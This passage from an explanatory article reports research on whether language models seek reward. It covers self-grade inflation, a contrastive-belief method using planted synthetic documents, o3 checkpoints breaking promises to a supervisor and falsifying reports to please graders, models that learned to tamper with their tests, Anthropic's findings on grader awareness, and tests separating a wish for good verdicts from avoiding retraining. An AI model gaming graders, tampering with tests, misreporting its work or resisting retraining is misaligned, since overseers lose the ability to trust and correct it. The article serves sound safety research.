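Inflation in the self-grade condition was only about 0.20 for film reviews, which may be because grades can't exceed 1. A model that is right 80% of the time can't inflate its average grade by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. This is a simpler explanation than Africa and Ting's suggestion that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks.

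Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but a correct answer earned nothing extra in this condition. Mistral may have kept doing arithmetic it already knew because it could get high grades for right and wrong answers alike, so training did not particularly discourage correct answers.

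These results show what training reinforces but not what goals the models have. Suppose a model grades its own answers 0.9 half the time and 0.6 the other half, regardless of their quality. The training code uses each grade as the reward and compares it with a running average, here 0.75. It therefore makes the 0.9s more likely and the 0.6s less likely, and it also reinforces whatever answers came with the 0.9s. The model can end up always giving itself the higher grade without representing reward at all, just as the robot with one weight keeps firing after engineers unplug its evaluator.

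If the model gives high grades to get reward, it should stop once it believes low grades earn more. If it gives them only out of habit, this belief should make no difference. Africa and Ting didn't test this, but another team has since built an experiment on the same principle.

### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* in 2026. They define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the evaluator that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can score well without being reward-seeking in this sense, so the definition is compatible with Turner's view that training can raise reward without producing a model that aims at it.

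In one of their examples, a user asks a model for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, a model that served the user and one that served the grader would both have given an odd number. More training on cases where the request and the grader's criterion match wouldn't separate the two models because, as Demski argued, feedback can't penalize a policy that predicts the feedback correctly.

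Putting a conflict in the prompt is an unreliable test, because models may recognize that they are being tested. One model appeared loyal to users when it sided with them over the grader, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice. Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim as true. The documents described what a grader or some other authority preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't simply copy the behavior.

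Most of the claims were about trivial coding style choices, such as whether to put text in single or double quotes, or whether to build a list with a loop or a one-line expression called a comprehension. Neither option is better in general in each case, so a model has little reason of its own to switch.

Early versions of the experiment described only one authority's preferences, and they failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to obey it, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learned what a grader liked might assume that users liked it too.

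The final design gives two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. If p₁ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

Δ = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Each term is a log-odds, so the measure remains useful even when a model already uses one style nearly all the time. For example, a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 90% to 96% both count as about 1.

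### Checking the method on models with known targets

To test whether the method could identify which authority a model was trying to please, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. One was trained to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure favored the authority that each version had been trained to please.

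On the other three sets of tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method, because gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward graders before this training and the user-pleasing version had learned its target least well. When they asked each version directly whom it aimed to please, the user-pleasing one named users 82% of the time, while the other two named their own targets 94% and 99%.

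But its behavior doesn't fit that explanation so well. In held-out situations where the authorities disagreed, it acted for its target 72% of the time, about as often as the other two. Even in this case, the measure moved toward users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. The method is therefore better at detecting a change in a model than at establishing which authority the model puts first.

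### Promises and code style during training

Højmark and colleagues then studied checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. They came from a training run that aimed to improve the abilities of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and included no safety training.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, and the last column gives Δ calculated from these figures.

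| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint usually did what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. This was also true of its good behavior. One copy kept its promise 91% of the time even though it had learned that the leadership would have preferred a finished task.

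Before any training on documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Teaching it that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, while teaching it that the grader rewards honesty changed it a lot. It had already been acting much as if it believed that finishing was what counted. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, the late checkpoint again responded much more strongly than the early one to what it believed the grader rewarded.

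The coding-style results show a similar trend. Across 14 sets of tests, the four checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average, as training went on, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. In one set that combined programming with moral dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the preference for the grader over users had grown.

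The late checkpoint also mentioned the planted preferences more often in its reasoning, so it might have followed the grader more because it remembered the documents better. To check this, the researchers kept only responses that recalled at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The preference for the grader still grew on average, but few responses from the early checkpoint were left to compare.

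A response could pass this filter by recalling only the grader's preference. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader prefers single quotes and uses them, without mentioning that the leadership wants double quotes. Some of the growth may come from the model thinking about the grader more often, without ranking it above the developer. Both patterns count as reward-seeking, but the model chooses between the two preferences only when it considers both. It does so in one transcript from the promise test, where it recalls that the leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, reasons that the grader runs tests on the code, and breaks the promise. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

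### Models trained to cheat

Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. Turner had already pointed out that a model can cheat on its tests without aiming at the score. A model that cares about its grader may also behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behavior. Højmark and colleagues tested whether learning to cheat makes a model more reward-seeking. They used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded for passing tests on their code. Both models had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests.

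The two copies of the unmodified gpt-oss-120b differed by an average of 33 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions, in the direction the grader preferred. The difference was 86 points for the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

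The synthetic documents didn't mention tampering with tests, so a narrow habit of tampering wouldn't explain why the models changed how they wrote lists. The result suggests they had learned something more general about satisfying graders. But Kimi didn't show this pattern consistently. On the promise test, its coding style shifted toward the grader less than in the other tests, and sometimes away from it, although these estimates were very uncertain.

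### How far the results extend

OpenAI didn't give these o3 checkpoints safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 released to the public. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to vary with the setting, because a model may take graders into account when it writes code but much less in ordinary conversation.

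The method also depends on models accepting the planted beliefs. The researchers searched the responses and found no clear case of a model doubting these beliefs, but more capable models might notice that their beliefs had been altered and hide how they would otherwise behave. A finding of no reward-seeking would also be hard to interpret because the model might not have absorbed the documents well enough. The team had to revise its documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results.

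Finally, training on documents produces a slightly different model from the one the researchers want to study. The results apply to the original only if the documents changed the intended beliefs and little else. The researchers didn't compare the two models on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

### What developers have found in their own models

Developers can also look for representations of a grader inside a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes such a search in coding environments used for training. Anthropic ran it on a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the final one.

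The main tool translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Because these descriptions can be made up, Anthropic compared them with the results of a simpler method. The researchers recorded the model's activity on a sentence about an assistant writing code, and again on versions that added that someone would grade the work. Activity in the transcripts the first tool had flagged was closer to the difference between these recordings than activity in the other transcripts. A third method couldn't detect grader awareness, and Anthropic suspects the method was at fault.

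Most of the awareness the researchers found was passive, meaning that the model only represented the existence of a grader. In some cases, the model seemed to be considering how to satisfy or exploit the grader. Nearly all of these came from environments Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit. In those environments, awareness increased during training, and the model rarely mentioned it in writing.

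The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded. The model became less likely to present small decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct, and announce that it was following instructions. Its reward in those environments also fell. The suppression affected how the model presented its work more than it affected the solutions.

This shows that representing a grader influenced the model's behavior, which is part of what reward-seeking requires. But Anthropic removed the representation without changing what the model believed the grader wanted, so it is unclear whether the model would have dropped those habits if it had believed the grader disliked them.

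Grader awareness was low when Anthropic staff used the model for real work. When researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the training environments must therefore also encourage the habits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, counts cases where the model wrote about a grader that its prompt hadn't mentioned. This happened in most of the longer agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed roughly level afterward. Earlier training on ideas about reward may explain why the awareness appeared so soon, as Turner's revised view would suggest, but the count doesn't identify its source.

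In environments meant to teach honesty and other aspects of alignment, the rate was about 5% by the end of training. Awareness of grading is more worrying in these environments, because a model that knows it is being graded on honesty may be honest only to get a good grade. The true rate could be higher than 5%, since the earlier Mythos model seldom stated its awareness. Anthropic says that most of the cases it counted in Mythos 5.1 didn't involve exploiting a grader.

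OpenAI has a broader term, "metagaming", for reasoning about oversight from outside the situation described in a prompt. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training or in a test. A model can think about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the o3 study, treats Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness and not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

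### Separating the verdict from what it leads to

Even a perfect measurement of reward-seeking wouldn't show that the verdict is a model's terminal goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to another end, such as stopping its developers from retraining it. When a grader is present, both models do what they believe it rewards.

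A model might also treat the grader's preferences as evidence about how to do its job well, as de Font-Reaulx proposes people do with reward signals. The conflict with the leadership's wishes makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model might think the grader knows more about the particular task.

A test for a terminal goal would have to separate the verdict from its consequences, as the earthquake separated the car keys from the chocolate. Suppose a grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Researchers could give three copies of a model different beliefs about what happens to the verdict. The table shows which style a model with only one goal should choose.

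| What the model believes | Goal: a good verdict | Goal: to avoid retraining | Goal: to please users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain it if the verdict is bad | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |
| The grader gives a verdict, but nobody uses it | Comprehensions | No preference | Loops |
| There is no verdict, and developers retrain it if users complain | No preference | Loops | Loops |

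The first row resembles the existing experiments, in which a model that wants good verdicts looks the same as one that wants to avoid retraining. In the other two rows, the two models can be told apart.

A model that follows graders out of habit could still choose comprehensions in the second row. To rule this out, researchers could adapt the test suggested for the lever-pressing rats and see whether the model takes a route to a good verdict that training never rewarded. They would also have to remove other consequences the model might care about, such as whether its developers release it or give it more responsibility. If the model kept pursuing good verdicts that no longer affected any of these, a terminal goal would become the more likely explanation, though the model could have other terminal goals as well.

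The experiment in the second row would be the hardest to set up, because the model has to believe that nobody will use the verdict. If it suspects that the researchers are watching its choice and will then decide what to do with it, it may try to please them instead.
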